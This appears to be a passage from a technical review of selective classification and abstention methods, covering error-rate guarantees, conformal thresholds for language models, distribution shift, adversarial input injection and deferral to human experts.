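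"Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks" chose thresholds for CIFAR-10 using about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. With a 1% limit on the error rate among answered images, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong. The paper set δ, the allowed probability that a bound fails, to 0.001, but its reported bounds are too low for that level of confidence. On the images used to choose the threshold for the 1% limit, the network answered 3,900 and got about 31 wrong. The paper's formula then gives an error bound of about 1.5%, rather than the reported 0.99%.

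Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids dividing δ among them. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests from the strictest threshold to the most lenient and stops at the first that fails. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, which happens with probability at most δ.

A hospital may want a separate guarantee for each group of patients, since the average error rate can be low even when one group's is high. Priye and colleagues divide δ among the groups and calculate how much data this takes. Suppose the limit is 10%, the true error rate is 5%, δ is 0.05 and the hospital wants an 80% chance of getting each guarantee. One group needs 179 answered and labelled cases, while fifty groups need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, fifty groups need 13,407 each, or about 670,000 in all. The data needed per group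 therefore depends much more on how close the true error rate is to the limit than on the number of groups.

No method can avoid abstaining if the model makes too many errors. Let μ be the model's error rate on all cases and α the limit for answered cases. Even if the model would have got every abstained case wrong, Kotte shows that it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all cases. With an error rate of 42% and a limit of 10%, that is 36%. The minimum is achievable only if the model's confidence ranks its errors well enough. With limits of 20% or lower, Kotte's most powerful test could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and limit.

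### A conformal threshold for language models

Conformal methods use labelled calibration cases to set a threshold. They assume that new cases are interchangeable with the calibration cases, but assume nothing about the model. Many conformal methods for language models guarantee that a set of candidate answers probably contains a good one. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that this guarantee generally doesn't control the error rate among accepted answers.

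Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC) uses a running total to keep the error rate among accepted answers within a limit, α. Each accepted error adds 1 − α, and each accepted correct answer subtracts α. With a limit of 10%, nine correct answers cancel one error. LEC chooses the most lenient threshold at which the total for the calibration cases is −1 or lower.

But the total can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, so the most lenient threshold that passes may have passed by luck. Standard conformal risk control assumes that the loss moves in only one direction. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the method can fail arbitrarily badly when this assumption doesn't hold, and gives guarantees that depend on how stable the chosen threshold is. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned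 Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an exact example in which LEC exceeds its limit even though all the cases come independently from the same source.

To repair LEC, they first use separate labelled data to find a safe threshold with some margin. The margin, η, is the threshold's coverage multiplied by the difference between the limit and its error rate. The method then looks for a more lenient threshold, but only among the next h calibration cases. In the less conservative of their two versions, h must satisfy

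(1 − α)·h ≤ (n + 1)·η·(1 − ε),

where n is the number of calibration cases and ε is a small correction for an unlucky sample.

For example, suppose the safe threshold accepts 60% of questions with an error rate of 5%, and the limit is 10%. The margin is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. With 1,000 calibration cases, h is 33, so the method can raise coverage by only about 3 percentage points. In practice, the developer has to estimate the margin cautiously, which reduces h further. On three question sets, the method accepted more answers than the safe threshold did, but only slightly more when the margin was small.

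This guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as future questions, so the threshold in use may still produce more error than the limit allows. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds for the chosen threshold itself with probability 1 − δ.

### Inputs unlike the calibration cases

Held-out and conformal guarantees no longer hold when new cases come from a different source. Kotte set thresholds on one data set and used them on another where the model's overall error rate was above the limit. The error rate on answered cases exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each case didn't help at any of the seven step sizes tested. A monitor given the correct answer to every case issued no certificates for these transfers, so it gave no false assurance.

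*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to some changes in the inputs and requires a minimum coverage, so a model can't meet the guarantee by refusing almost everyone. Rabanser also shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while keeping its accuracy high.

Liu and colleagues assume that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers doesn't. If blurred X-rays are three times as common at a new hospital, each blurred X-ray in the old labelled data counts three times. The method needs labelled cases from the old setting, unlabelled cases from the new one, and a known limit on how much more common any kind of input can become.

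If that limit is all the developer knows about the weights, no procedure can reliably give both guarantees, however much data there is. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the weights for groups of inputs defined in advance, and assume the weight is constant within each group. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method issued 583 certificates when given the true weights and only 8 when it had to estimate them, all of them correct. When they moved a system from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles, the method issued no certificate.

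Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, allow an adversary to add any number of arbitrary inputs to a stream of T cases. Abstaining on an added input is free, but abstaining on a normal one counts as an error. For any a from 0 up to 1, their method makes at most on the order of

T^a mistakes and d·T^(1−a) unnecessary abstentions.

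With a = 1/2 and a million cases, the bounds are 1,000 mistakes and 1,000·d abstentions, up to a constant factor. There is also a proof that no method can do better in general by more than a constant factor. A similar guarantee holds if the system sees the correct label only after it answers.

The assumptions are strict because they require the adversary to choose the added inputs in advance and every label to follow one fixed rule from a known class. They exclude ambiguous cases, such as an X-ray that could show either pneumonia or an old scar. The number d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For a large neural network, d can be in the millions, which makes the limit on abstentions too high to be useful.

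Other methods use feedback that arrives after deployment. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) aims to keep the error rate among answered cases below a limit as conditions change, but needs a batch of labelled cases after each change. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) learns from partial feedback on a language model's answers, without assuming that the cases come from one source. The gap between its guaranteed error rate and the chosen rate shrinks as √(log K / T), where K is the number of candidate rules and T is the number of cases. With 100 rules, the gap is about 0.02 after 10,000 cases, up to a constant, but the guarantee is weak for the first few hundred cases.

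### Experts who change and answers nobody can check

A guarantee of selective accuracy covers only the cases that the model answers. Suppose a hospital defers 30% of its X-rays to radiologists, and their error rate on those X-rays rises from 5% to 15% because their workload is heavier. The system's overall error rate rises by 3 percentage points, although the model's selective accuracy hasn't changed. The H-consistency results assume that the expert's behaviour is fixed. Dang and colleagues' online method allows experts to change, but its bound compares the system only with the best fixed rule, which may perform poorly after a large change.

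*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a guarantee for a related problem, in which a system imitates an expert and has to stop when its training no longer determines what it should do. For example, a car trained on dry roads should pull over in a blizzard. The system compares several policies that all match the expert's recorded actions, and stops as soon as they disagree.

The guarantee requires recordings of the expert's actions in the old environment and of the situations the expert meets in the new one, such as dashcam footage without steering data. With enough recordings, the system rarely stops in the old environment, and in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. If the expert behaves differently in the two environments, the guarantee weakens gradually as the difference grows. It covers imitating an expert, so a hospital can't use it to check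 whether its radiologist has become less reliable.

Guarantees from held-out data also need correct answers to compare with the model's, and these may exist only for some cases. For example, a hospital learns whether a patient had a disease only if a doctor ordered the test. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate a model's error rate in a new setting when answers are missing in this way and the mix of patients also changes. They assume that the decision to test depended only on information in the records. On intensive-care data, their estimates were closer to the true error rate than those of methods that corrected for only the missing answers or only the change in patients.

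That assumption fails if doctors ordered tests partly because of something they saw but didn't record. If nobody ever checks a certain kind of answer, held-out cases and later feedback can't show how often the model gets it right.
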